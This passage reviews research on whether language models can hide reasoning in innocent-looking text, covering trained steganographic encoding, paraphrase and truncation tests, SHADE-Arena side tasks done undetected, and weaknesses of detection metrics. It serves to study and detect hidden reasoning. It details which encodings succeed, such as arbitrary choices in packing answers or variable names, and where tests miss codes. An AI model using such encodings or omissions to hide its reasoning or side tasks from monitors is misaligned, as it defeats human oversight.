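Where a model learned steganographic reasoning, it needed between 2.4 and 20 times as many training steps as for messaging. Encoded reasoning took at most 200 steps in every case. The hard part is therefore computing and hiding the results in ordinary text at the same time. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the model has to read the old value, compute the new one, encode it and continue the visible text within a single forward pass, and that training has to develop new internal mechanisms for this. They did not test this explanation.

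The entries that begin with "not by" are weaker evidence than they look. Qwen did not produce a fully correct record of the running total until step 4,300, and fewer than 10% of its records were fully correct until about step 9,500. Within roughly 900 more steps, more than 90% were. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 9,000 would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. The researchers stopped gpt-oss-120B at ten times its messaging budget, half of what Qwen needed, and Inkling, the largest model at 975 billion parameters, at only twice its budget.

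### The exception: arbitrary choices in a packing task

The result was very different when the visible task involved many arbitrary choices. The models had to fill a container with valuable items without exceeding a weight limit by trying a series of random packings and reporting the best. The task doesn't determine which packings to try, so the choice of items in each one can record a hidden state while the text still makes sense.

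With prompting alone, GPT-5.5 stored all 24 states of the keep-or-flip task correctly. Its final answers were right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately, which is no better than guessing. None of the other eight models stored all the states correctly. Accuracy fell to chance within the first few positions for most of them, and by around the twelfth for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a larger relative of the Qwen model above.

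Reinforcement learning also worked here, taking the smaller Qwen model from chance to 100% encoding accuracy on a nine-step version in about 20 training steps. In a further test, the researchers rewarded only the final answer, with the usual deduction for suspicious text. This is closer to normal training, which doesn't reward the intermediate steps of hidden reasoning. The smaller model stayed at chance for all 40 training steps. The larger one reached 100% by step 30, and its hidden record also became perfect, even though nothing rewarded it. The prompt had explained the code, but the model learned by itself that using it helped. Its text was also more conspicuous, with an average suspicion score of 5.2, compared with a final score of 1.2 in the run that rewarded every position.

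Schulz and colleagues attribute the exception to the lack of competing work. If the visible task doesn't determine the choice, the model only has to do the hidden computation at that point, and the condition becomes much like encoded reasoning. They point out that the transcripts of AI agents contain many unimportant choices like this, such as variable names. The overall difficulty of steganographic reasoning is therefore little reassurance when monitoring code.

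### Changing one stored value

The researchers tested whether a model uses its hidden record or only writes down values it has computed internally. They replaced one stored value in a trained model's text with a wrong one and let the model continue from there. A model that reads its record will carry the error into later values, while one that recomputes the state from the instructions will return to the correct values.

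They did this for eight trained models, 20 times at each of the nine positions. In the two packing runs, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error. In Qwen's running total, the share depended on the error's position. It was 2.5%, 8%, 19% and 45% for errors in the first, second, third and fourth values, and 80% to 95% for errors after that. The model could apparently recompute three or four steps internally and relied on its record beyond that. Models that failed at steganographic reasoning also stopped storing correct values after the first few positions, which suggests that they had reached the same internal limit.

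The baseline for these percentages is the rate expected from random guessing, which depends on the number of states. A model that guessed would follow the error half the time in a binary task, a third of the time in a running total modulo 3, and a fifth of the time in the shell game. On the running total, Nemotron-3-Super followed the error in 28% of later values, slightly below chance, and returned to the correct value in 43%. Inkling-Small, after the same kind of training on the same task, followed the error in 53% and returned to the correct value in 24%. In the shell game, gpt-oss-120B followed the error in 39%, well above chance, and returned to the correct value in 18%, about chance. Two models can therefore produce equally accurate hidden records but depend on them to very different degrees.

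Error injection also takes the model off-distribution, because it has to continue a text containing a mistake it would rarely have made itself. Many of the later values matched neither the correct sequence nor the altered one, which suggests that the change sometimes just disrupted the model's reasoning. The experiment shows whether the model relies more on the record or on its internal computation when the two disagree, but this may differ when they agree.

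The researchers injected errors only into models they had trained, so the evidence that GPT-5.5 used its hidden record is the rise in its score from 46% to 92%. They compared this score with immediate answers and with plain reasoning, but not with an equally long packing answer that contained no hidden record. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra forward passes, but the record probably mattered, given the 24 perfect values and the trained models' behaviour on the same task.

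### An apparent gain without a code

A score above the baseline can also be misleading. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a hidden state slightly better when told to encode its reasoning (75.6% accuracy compared with 72.1%). OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven models of similar ability. Two of them gained 12.1 and 8.5 percentage points.

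Much of this advantage came from the prompt. The encoding instructions repeated the explanation of the hidden task, and the baseline prompt did not. When the researchers added the repeated explanation to the baseline without mentioning any code, six of the seven models improved by 3.6 to 8.3 points. In a larger follow-up, the same two models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5-nano, still beat this fairer baseline by 5.3 and 3.7 points.

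The advantage remained, but the researchers could not find the hidden values. Decoding the texts with the requested code gave results below chance, mostly because the models rarely wrote the kind of sentence the code required. Texts that recorded the values more accurately did not lead to better answers either. In the condition where Qwen3-235B gained most, writing an ordinary answer first did not help, so extra length alone was not the cause. Schulz and colleagues think the instruction may have made the models work through the task one step at a time as they wrote, but they have not tested this. They looked only for the requested code, so they cannot rule out an unrequested pattern like the one Tailor and colleagues found, though one is unlikely here.

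### NEST, ciphers and constrained language

Karpov added the control that is missing for GPT-5.5, a comparison with filler text. In the latest version of *NEST*, models solved hidden arithmetic, equation and maze problems while answering an unrelated question, and encoded their working in their wording. The filler text was 400 full stops before the answer, which gives a model extra forward passes but no written working to read back. Each model could usually solve the problems with plain reasoning but not by answering directly.

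Karpov counted a success only if the hidden answer was correct, the monitor detected nothing, and both the direct answer and the filler-text version failed on the same problem. Across 18 combinations of model and problem type, with 50 problems each, the success rate was zero in most combinations and never exceeded 11%. The comparison between hidden reasoning and filler text uses only problems that exactly one of the two methods solved.

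| Model | Solved only with hidden reasoning | Solved only with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

Karpov concludes that filler text beats hidden reasoning in all five models, but the results are clear only for the three Claude models. The GPT models' splits of 14 to 11 and 18 to 9 could be due to chance. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the first more than two times in three, and at least as uneven as the second about one time in eight. Still, none of the five models gained anything from the hidden record that it could not have gained from full stops.

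In a separate test, 34 models only had to hide a given sequence of numbers, with no reasoning required. With four digits to hide, Claude Opus 4.5 got the whole sequence right 54% of the time and got 92% of the individual numbers right. At 50 digits, it got only 12% of the numbers right. Its perfect score on eight single digits was for evenly spaced sequences. Eight single digits can form only a handful of these, such as 1 to 8 or 2 to 9, so each message contained less than 3 bits. Eight freely chosen digits could hold 27 bits, but the test supports that figure only if the model would do as well with random digits.

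A model that reasons in cipher does not also have to make its text look innocent. *All Code, No Thought* (Karpov, Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025) tested 28 ciphers on ten models and found that the models lost accuracy when reasoning in all but trivial ciphers. Models learned encoded reasoning easily in 2026, but they received training or worked examples and only had to replace a few possible states with a few code words, which is a much smaller translation task than putting a whole argument into cipher.

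Milder restrictions on language do less harm. In an informal one-week test, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to reason in rhyme, short words, a small vocabulary or numbers alone, and the testers deleted any text that broke the rule. The models still did better than without reasoning, except when they could use only numbers. The testers doubted that the restricted words conveyed the steps of the solution and thought almost any extra text gives a model more room to compute. Without a control that uses filler text of the same length, the result can't be counted as encoded reasoning.

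### Where these tests could miss the ability

The most capable models were only prompted, which is the weakest form of encouragement. Karpov used only prompts, and Schulz and colleagues trained small and medium-sized models but could not afford large reinforcement learning runs on frontier ones. Their packing results suggest that this omission matters, since only GPT-5.5 succeeded with prompts and only the larger Qwen model learned from a reward for the final answer. They call on frontier developers' safety teams to run this kind of training on their own models.

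The tests did not properly measure the abilities of some models. Schulz and colleagues left Claude models out of most of the prompting experiments because they often refuse to hide information. Claude Opus 4.7 returned empty answers in Karpov's preliminary test, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 55% of the number-hiding trials. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused and then hid part of the sequence anyway. Counting refusals as failures lowers a model's measured ability, even though a refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to hide information. Karpov also excluded current Gemini models because their separate internal reasoning cannot be reliably switched off.

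The choice of code can also decide the result. In Karpov's preliminary test, every model failed with formatting schemes, so the reasoning experiment used only a wording scheme. Schulz and colleagues found that several models hid messages in formatting accurately, but each mark in the schemes they tested stored a whole value, while Karpov's schemes spread each digit over several binary marks. *StegoBench*, a benchmark of 18 ways to hide messages in text, found that fine-tuning succeeds when the encoding reduces to local choices of individual tokens. Schulz and colleagues think it unlikely that any code is both as easy as the packing choices and usable in any text, but they tested only a few codes.

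A hidden task can also be too easy to show whether steganographic reasoning helps. On the ten-step keep-or-flip task, GPT-5.5 was right 45 times out of 50 without any reasoning, so even a perfect hidden record could add only 10 percentage points. With one formatting scheme, it answered correctly in all 49 of its inconspicuous texts. Outside the packing task, this is the only case in which steganographic reasoning beat the baseline, and it may well be chance, given how many combinations were tested. Karpov avoided this problem by adjusting the difficulty for each model, aiming for about 90% accuracy with plain reasoning and 30% without. No suitable maze difficulty existed for Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, so the experiment could not test whether a hidden record would help them solve mazes.

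## Training on paraphrased reasoning: the Claude 3.7 Sonnet test

The models in the 2026 tests hid their working because their prompts told them to or their training rewarded it. A reasoning model could also develop a code on its own during reinforcement learning, and researchers would then have no list of hidden values to compare with its text. Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the Redwood Research capacity test, looked for such a code in Claude 3.7 Sonnet in an experiment Anthropic published in 2025. He trained one copy of a model on Claude's original reasoning traces and another on paraphrases of them. The two copies solved maths problems about equally well.

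### Two copies of one base model

1. Roger collected 10,000 traces in which an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a version saved partway through training) had solved a maths problem correctly.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, paraphrased each trace as a whole. In about one case in ten, the paraphrase was at least 25% shorter or longer than the original, and Roger discarded both.
3. He took the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had learned to predict text but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. He fine-tuned one copy on the original traces and another on the paraphrases, in both cases including the final answers.
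4. Each copy then solved problems from the MATH benchmark without any paraphraser, and Roger compared their accuracy over 1,500 attempts.

The base model has not had the training that would have produced a code, so it has to learn any code from the traces. If the code helps solve problems and paraphrasing destroys it, the copy trained on the original traces should score higher than the copy trained on the paraphrases.

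### Why the paraphraser comes before training

Paraphrasing each paragraph as the original model writes it, and letting the model continue from the paraphrase, would be more direct but risks the off-distribution effect. Accuracy had already dropped by 7% when the model only had to split its reasoning into blocks. Roger also expected the effect to build up, because the model would imitate the paraphraser's style in its next paragraph and the paraphraser would then be rewording text in its own style. A copy trained on paraphrases avoids this problem because it writes the kind of text it has learned to write.

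However, training on paraphrased traces can hide a code. If a paraphraser always swaps bulleted and numbered lists, the original model will misread every bit it stored in them and its accuracy will fall, revealing the code, but a copy trained on the swapped traces will learn the swapped code and lose no accuracy. The test therefore works only if the paraphraser scrambles the code instead of translating it, which was the purpose of the random wording and the standardisation rules.

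Roger also outlined a compromise, which is to fine-tune a model on traces whose first few blocks are paraphrases, so that it gets used to them, and then paraphrase its reasoning while it runs. He noted that this model, too, might learn a paraphrased version of the code.

### How much a small gap can hide

Let $A_{\text{orig}}$ and $A_{\text{para}}$ be the accuracies of the two copies, and let $E$ be the part of the accuracy that depends on a code. If the paraphraser removes at least a fraction $d$ of that part, then

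$$E \le \frac{A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{para}}}{d}.$$

Roger thought it very likely that his paraphraser broke at least a fifth of any link between the form of the text and its content. With $d = 0.2$, he estimated that encoded reasoning contributed at most about 7 percentage points, which implies a measured gap of about 1.4 points. By comparison, reasoning raised accuracy by more than 50 points over answering immediately. He said a gap of 5 points in a future model would worry him a great deal, because by the same calculation encoded reasoning could contribute up to 25 points, about half the benefit of reasoning.

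The estimate is rough because, at an accuracy of around 80%, the standard error of a score from 1,500 attempts is about 1 point. The true gap could therefore be nearly 3 points larger than the measured one, which would raise the limit from 7 points to about 20. Roger acknowledged that the comparison with 50 points can also be misleading. If a few readable lines give most of the benefit, the last few points could come from a lot of hidden reasoning.

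The value of $d$ is the weakest part of the calculation, because the effect of breaking a fifth of the links depends on the code. Error correction might preserve all the information, but a code that keeps a running state would lose almost all of it. If the paraphraser replaces a fifth of binary records with random ones, a tenth of all records are wrong, and after 24 steps the state is correct about 50% of the time. The test is therefore much better at detecting long hidden calculations than a few bits protected by error correction.

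### What the paraphrases changed

Anthropic's published sample traces give some idea of how thorough the paraphraser was. In one, the model has to find the fourth corner of a rectangle from three complex numbers. The paraphrase changes the connecting sentences and the layout of the equations but keeps the equations themselves, the variable names and the order of the steps, so any information hidden in those choices would have survived.

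The paraphraser also changed the surface meaning. In the rectangle trace, the model says it is making the problem too complicated, and the paraphraser replaces this with "This is wrong." In a trigonometry trace, the model reaches the correct answer, −2, and decides to recheck its computation. The paraphraser adds "This is wrong" before the check. The copy trained on paraphrases picked up the phrase. In its own attempt at the trigonometry problem, it gives the correct sine and cosine, declares them wrong and tries something else.

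Accuracy barely fell despite such damage, so the result is somewhat stronger than a comparison with perfect paraphrases would have been. The same damage could also cause a false alarm. If a paraphraser repeatedly labels correct steps as mistakes, a copy of the model trained on its text might well do worse, even if the original reasoning contained no hidden code.

### Rougher paraphrases and weaker models

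In a second version, Roger cut each trace into chunks and paraphrased each chunk separately, with a slightly different prompt. The style of these traces was less consistent, and the copies trained on them did slightly worse. Unlike in the main experiment, he kept paraphrases whose length had changed a lot, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

This small drop has two plausible explanations. An inconsistent paraphraser is less likely to translate a code into another regular code, so chunking may have destroyed hidden information that the first version preserved. Inconsistent text is also harder to imitate, which may have caused the drop instead. For example, one of the chunked samples contains the sentence "This doesn't help with X", apparently a template that the paraphraser left unfilled. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Paraphrasing each trace several times in different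 styles, and training on all the versions, would make a fixed translation even less likely.

Roger also repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. All of them scored much lower than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model, but each scored about the same whether it had learned from originals or paraphrases. This is weaker support than it seems, because a model that struggles to imitate ordinary reasoning is also less likely to pick up a subtle code.

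### Word dropout

Deleting words at random can also damage a fragile code. Roger tried this with one of the weaker base models, removing either 5% or 20% of the words from the traces before fine-tuning. Accuracy fell slightly with 5% removed and much more with 20% removed.

If a code records each hidden value in one particular word, a calculation with $k$ values survives intact with probability

$$(1-r)^k,$$

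where $r$ is the share of deleted words. For 24 values, this is 29% when 5% of the words are missing and 0.5% when 20% are missing. So even the milder deletion would badly damage a long hidden calculation, unless the code stored each value more than once.

But deleting words also damages ordinary prose, and a model has to learn to reason in sentences with missing words, so the fall in accuracy is weak evidence by itself. Comparing the originals with the paraphrases is more useful. If only the originals contained a fragile code, deleting words should have hurt them more, but Roger found no significant difference. Anthropic calls the evidence ambiguous, which seems right, especially since this weaker model may never have learned a code that the traces contained.

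### Empty traces and counting

The main result would be meaningless if the model could solve the problems without a trace, so Roger trained a copy to answer after an empty trace. This copy did poorly, and its true score was probably a little lower, because he graded its answers slightly more leniently than the other answers in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet test.

He trained another copy on filler text, which was a count from 1 to 3,000 before the answer, and it also did poorly. With one of the weaker base models, counting was no better than answering immediately. The benefit of a trace therefore came from its content and not just its length. Other models may still be able to use filler text, since Pfau and colleagues had trained models to compute while writing meaningless dots. A copy trained only to imitate counting may never have learned to use the extra forward passes.

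### How the test could miss a code

The most obvious way for a hidden code to escape detection in this test is for the paraphraser to preserve it. This is possible in practice, since Zhou and May's codes survive ordinary paraphrasing. The paraphraser in this test also belonged to the same family as the suspected model, so it might have recognised and kept a code that both had learned. Roger thought this very unlikely. He had tried using Claude 3.5 Haiku instead, but found that getting it to paraphrase long texts was very hard.

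If the paraphraser translates the code consistently, the translation is harder to notice because the paraphrases can look thoroughly reworded. Random sampling helps only if it changes the feature that carries the code. For example, a paraphraser might vary its verbs but still convert every list in the same way.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography*, Anwar and colleagues point out that the test could also miss a code if the base model fails to learn it from the original traces. Both copies would then rely on the readable reasoning and score the same. This is a serious concern because the Qwen model that Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned on correct examples needed thousands of training steps to learn steganographic reasoning. Training steps and traces are different units, and a code that a model finds by itself may be easier for its own base model to learn than one that researchers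 invented. Still, fine-tuning on 10,000 traces may be too brief for the base model to learn the code.

Comparing the copy trained on originals with the model that wrote them is a partial check for this. If the copy does as well, it can't be missing much that matters on these problems. If it does much worse, it may have failed to learn a code in the originals, but the ordinary limits of learning by imitation could also explain the gap.

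Anthropic mentions that encoded reasoning might help a model find good strategies during reinforcement learning that it can later carry out in plain words. A copy trained on paraphrases would then benefit from the code without ever using it. As a comparison, Anthropic notes that training a small model on the traces of DeepSeek's R1, a strong reasoning model, seems to work better than giving the small model its own reinforcement learning. If the code only helps the model find strategies during training, the finished model wouldn't need it to get the right answers, and a monitor that reads its traces would miss less.

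A paraphraser that gives all the traces a uniform style may also make them easier to imitate, and this gain could hide the loss of a code. To test for this, an experimenter could plant a known code in some traces, confirm that a copy learns to use it, and check that paraphrasing lowers that copy's accuracy. Without such a model organism, nobody knows how large a code must be for the test to detect it.

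Finally, the test can only detect hidden information that affects the answers to maths problems. A model could secretly encode a suspicion that it is being tested, or keep track of a second goal, without becoming better or worse at maths. The traces also came from a model that was allowed fairly long reasoning. A hidden code would help most when reasoning has to be short, and Roger agreed that the experiment was worth repeating with tighter limits.

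### False alarms and the critique by Anwar and colleagues

A gap between the two copies would not prove that a code existed. The paraphrases might be harder to learn because their style is rare in the base model's original training data. To reduce this risk, Roger asked for plain English and standard mathematical notation. Anwar and colleagues add that the paraphraser might remove legitimate reasoning steps.

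Their general objection is that the test mixes up the properties of a trace with those of the paraphraser and the fine-tuning. They credit the test with measuring a trace's effect on performance, which means it could in principle detect a code that leaves no statistical sign in the text. They propose comparing how useful the same unaltered trace is to two different readers. This requires no paraphraser or retraining but has its own difficulties.

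The objection is correct, but some parts of it matter more than others for the published findings. Roger's test and the later ones found almost no gap, so false positives are not a concern in these results. It is still unclear whether the test would have detected a code if one existed. The critique's point about the base model matters most here, because a better paraphraser would not solve that problem.

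### Developers' tests in 2026

The result that Anwar and colleagues cite is in Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests). Anthropic's researchers took 11,000 maths traces from the model's reinforcement learning, paraphrased them with Claude Sonnet 4, and fine-tuned the Opus 4.6 base model on either the originals or the paraphrases. They kept only the final answers from the visible responses that followed the traces. They also changed the paraphrasing prompt so that the paraphraser repeated large chunks of the text less often than Roger's had, which suggests that his left too much of the original intact.

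The two copies performed very similarly on AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition for school students. AIME has two papers a year with 15 questions each, so if Anthropic used both, its 16 attempts per question make 480 answers. At accuracies between 80% and 90%, two equally good copies could differ by 4 or 5 points by chance, so this test is less precise than the one on MATH.

Anthropic concludes that humans could probably understand most of the information the model uses in its maths traces. The experiment directly supports a narrower claim, that the model doesn't need any information lost in Sonnet 4's paraphrases. If the two models used words in the same odd way, the paraphrases could preserve information that human readers would miss. Such a shared habit is conceivable because Opus 4.6 first learned to reason from the traces of earlier Claude models.

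In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, reported the same test, using 9,000 traces, the same paraphraser and an internal maths benchmark. The two scores were again very similar, both about 86.4% according to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card.

Because the test is expensive, the traces for both cards came from checkpoints before the final version. Anthropic expects encoded reasoning to emerge gradually, and the checkpoint came after most of the reinforcement learning. The assumption of gradual emergence is open to doubt because, in Schulz and colleagues' packing task, a model learned to encode perfectly within about 20 training steps, although its prompt had explained the code. Testing the final version would remove the need for this assumption.

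The choice of maths problems also matters because a model might disguise its reasoning only on other topics. During the training of Opus 4.6, a technical error made the reward depend on the content of the traces in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. According to Anthropic, all of these episodes involved requests for long reports on misuse-related topics. If they had taught the model to disguise its reasoning, maths problems would be the wrong place to look for the effect.

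### Encoded reasoning and monitoring rates

The same two cards report how often a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. In this test, SHADE-Arena, the model must complete a long main task and the side task while avoiding suspicion. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts. Against a stronger monitor, it did so in 0% to 3% of attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in roughly 4% to 5%.

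It is unclear from these rates whether a model wrote about the side task in code or left it out of the trace. Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 either referred to it less suspiciously or avoided mentioning it. The paraphrasing test would not detect an omission, because the trace would contain nothing to scramble. The card for Mythos Preview therefore warns that even though the model probably doesn't encode its reasoning, it may not always write down what a monitor would need to know. A more direct test for a code in SHADE-Arena would be to paraphrase the traces while the model works and check whether it still completes the side task, though unfamiliar text would again be a problem.

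OpenAI's work on a third question found that models control their traces poorly. This makes deliberate disguise less likely, but it doesn't show whether a model's ordinary traces already contain a code learned in training.

In March 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to have publicly reported tests meant to rule out encoded reasoning. Outside researchers cannot easily run the paraphrase test on other companies' models, because it requires the base model and thousands of unedited traces. They could run it on open models whose developers have released the base version. They could also plant a code in such a model first, to find out how small a code the test can detect.

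## Truncating and paraphrasing a trace, then measuring the answer's probability

An experimenter can edit a single trace, give it back to the model that wrote it and see how the answer changes. The edit can cut the trace short, insert a mistake or reword it. This test takes less compute than training two copies of a base model because it requires no training, only a model that will continue from reasoning text that someone else has supplied.

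### Cutting, corrupting and rewording in 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied all three edits to traces from an Anthropic assistant model with 175 billion parameters. The model predates reinforcement learning for long reasoning, and its traces averaged only four sentences. The researchers sampled 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice sets.

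For the truncation test, which they call early answering, the researchers cut each trace after each sentence in turn, asked the model for an answer each time, and counted how often it differed from the answer after the complete trace. For the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued from there. The last two columns below give the share of changed answers, averaged over the cut or error positions.

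| Question set | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 11% | 20% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

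The complete trace changed the model's immediate answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% on three of the easier sets. On LogiQA, truncation changed a quarter of the answers although the trace raised accuracy by only one point, so a model can rely on a trace while gaining little accuracy from it.

In the paraphrase test, a model that could not see the question reworded the start of a trace, and the original model wrote the rest. The researchers repeated this with the first sentence reworded, then the first two, and so on. They did not paraphrase complete traces because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, which a paraphrase would preserve. Accuracy was almost the same with paraphrased and original text.

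They also looked for a subtler sign of a code. If a message ran through the whole trace, rewording the first half would corrupt it and the model would have to reconstruct its working, so supplying more paraphrased text would bring the model no closer to its original answer. But agreement with the original answer rose steadily with the amount of paraphrased text, except for a flatter stretch in the six-sentence traces on AQuA and LogiQA.

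This result rests mainly on AQuA. On the other seven datasets, the trace raised accuracy by less than 5 points or lowered it, so there was little benefit that a hidden code could explain. The model could also redo lost steps as it continued, and four sentences leave little room for a long hidden calculation.

### What truncation removes

Truncation can't isolate hidden information, because it removes the ordinary meaning of a passage along with anything hidden in it. Let $K$ be the part of the trace that the experimenter keeps, $R$ the part that follows, and $R'$ a paraphrase of $R$. The effect of $R$ on the probability of answer $A$ to question $Q$ then splits into two terms:

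$$\log_2\frac{P(A\mid Q,K,R)}{P(A\mid Q,K)} = \log_2\frac{P(A\mid Q,K,R')}{P(A\mid Q,K)} + \log_2\frac{P(A\mid Q,K,R)}{P(A\mid Q,K,R')}.$$

The left side is the effect that truncation measures. On the right, the first term is the part of that effect that survives rewording, and the second is the part that rewording removes. Suppose the answer has a probability of 80% after the full trace, 40% after the paraphrased trace and 10% after the truncated one. Truncation lowers the answer's log probability by 3 bits. Paraphrasing preserves 2 of those bits and removes 1. An experimenter who only truncated the trace would measure the 3 bits but could not tell how many of them were hidden.

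These bits measure the information this model can use, not the text's capacity. The last term equals the hidden part only if the paraphraser keeps all the surface meaning and destroys all the code.

### Three scores on one scale

Liu and colleagues turn their comparisons of answer probabilities into three scores. Let $p_{\text{orig}}$ be the probability of the model's answer after its original trace. The other three probabilities are for the same answer:

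- $p_{\text{nec}}$, after deleting the trace and telling the model not to reason
- $p_{\text{para}}$, after GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, has reworded the whole trace
- $p_{\text{sub}}$, after replacing the trace with an equally long one about an unrelated task

The scores are

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{nec}}}{-(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{nec}})},$$

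$$\text{Paraphrasability} = \frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p_{\text{orig}}}{-(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p_{\text{orig}})},$$

$$\text{Substantivity} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{sub}}}{-(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{sub}})}.$$

All three scores lie between −1 and 1, and higher values are healthier. Deleting or replacing a healthy trace should give positive scores, and rewording it should give a Paraphrasability of zero. A trace that contains a code should have a negative Paraphrasability.

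| Kind of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | positive | zero | positive |
| Encoded in the text | positive | negative | positive |
| Done inside the network during irrelevant text | positive | zero | zero |
| Written to justify a known answer | zero | no prediction | no prediction |

To check these predictions, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to create one model organism for each fault, using 5,000 examples per task. The tasks were counting the swaps that make a binary string alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected region in a grid. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, had solved only 15% to 18% of these problems without a trace and at least 92.5% with one. If OLMo resembles Qwen in this respect, a trace helps far more on these tasks than on most of the 2023 question sets.

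The encoded organism learned to write its reasoning with a fixed codebook, replacing digits and technical terms with other words. In the grid task, for example, it replaced numbers with the names of sea creatures. Any reader would notice these substitutions, so the organism is a test case for encoded reasoning but not for steganographic reasoning.

Liu and colleagues compared each organism with the original model using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. As fine-tuning progressed, Paraphrasability separated the encoded organism from the healthy one, and Necessity did the same for the organism that justified known answers.

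Necessity's success on that organism is weak evidence for the metric, however, because the prompt contained the correct answer both with and without the trace. Any model able to copy a number would have scored near zero. It is still unknown whether Necessity would detect a model that reaches an answer internally before it starts writing.

### Why equal scores can mean different losses

The scores are easier to interpret in terms of surprise, $s = -\log_2 p$, which is the number of bits by which an answer of probability $p$ surprises the model. Paraphrasability then becomes

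$$\frac{s_{\text{orig}} - s_{\text{para}}}{s_{\text{orig}} + s_{\text{para}}},$$

which depends only on the ratio of the two surprises. If the answer's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the natural logarithms are −0.0101 and −0.0305. The numerator is −0.0204, the denominator is 0.0405, and the score is about −0.50. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the numerator is −0.223, the denominator is 1.609, and the score is about −0.14.

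| Probability before | Probability after | Bits lost | Paraphrasability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 | −0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | −0.05 |

The second paraphrase removes eleven times as many bits as the first but gets a much milder score. A score can therefore be strongly negative for a trivial change if the model was confident, or mild for a substantial change if it was uncertain. In an average over many questions, those where the model was almost certain can dominate. The scores are useful for comparing versions of one model that are about equally confident, but measuring how much information the wording contributed also requires the two probabilities.

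### A code that the score stops detecting

The encoded organism's Paraphrasability signal was clearest early in fine-tuning and weakened later, most visibly in the grid task. The organism was still writing in code at the last checkpoint, so the weaker signal is a false negative. A developer who tested only the finished model could have missed a code that a test earlier in fine-tuning would have caught.

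Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the organism is hard to train without losing accuracy. The formula may also contribute. In each of the last two rows of the table above, the answer loses a fifth of its probability, but the score is much closer to zero in the row where the model is less confident. If fine-tuning made the organism less confident in its answers, its score could have weakened even though the paraphraser did as much damage as before. Alternatively, the organism may have become better at reading damaged code. The raw probabilities at each checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations.

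The signal was also small. Liu and colleagues tried three combinations of paraphrasing model and settings on the encoded organism, and the average scores were −0.048, −0.037 and −0.020. Even at −0.048, paraphrasing raised the surprise by only about 10%, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 47%. The standard deviations, between 0.043 and 0.059, were larger than the averages. If the scores follow a normal distribution, between a fifth and a third of the organism's traces would score above zero. The researchers propose using the scores on models in production, but on this evidence a single trace isn't enough to judge a model, though an average over many traces might be.

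The organism's prompt also contained the complete codebook and a worked example, both when it wrote its traces and when the researchers measured the probabilities before and after paraphrasing. The experiment therefore shows that the score can respond to a code that the prompt explains. A model that had developed its own code would have to rely on what it had learned, and its score might be stronger or weaker. A model that can see the codebook might repair damaged code words more easily, but it might also depend more strictly on the listed words.

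Choosing a baseline is also difficult when a model's history is unknown. Liu and colleagues treat the original OLMo model as healthy but acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for every model. If the starting model already uses a code, a later version with the same code will show no change.

### When a paraphrase removes doubt

Rewording can also harm reasoning by removing something that anyone can read. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited traces from nine open reasoning models on maths, science and logic problems. They cut each trace at one of five points, made a change and let the model continue eight times. Most changes affected only the last step, for example by adding random characters or a false mathematical fact. For the paraphrase, another model reworded everything up to the cut.

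The models usually recovered from all of these edits. Paraphrasing, which the researchers had classed as harmless, caused the most consistent fall in accuracy.

They attribute this to expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text and 8% in the continuations. The models had picked up the paraphraser's more confident style. The traces also became 22% to 62% shorter in seven of the nine models, but more than tripled in length in the other two.

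A further test partly supports this explanation. On the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised by 3 percentage points the share of problems that the models solved in most attempts. One ordinary word is unlikely to restore a destroyed code, so this part of the loss probably didn't come from hidden information. But the word also helped after most other edits, so the test doesn't show that missing doubt caused the whole drop.

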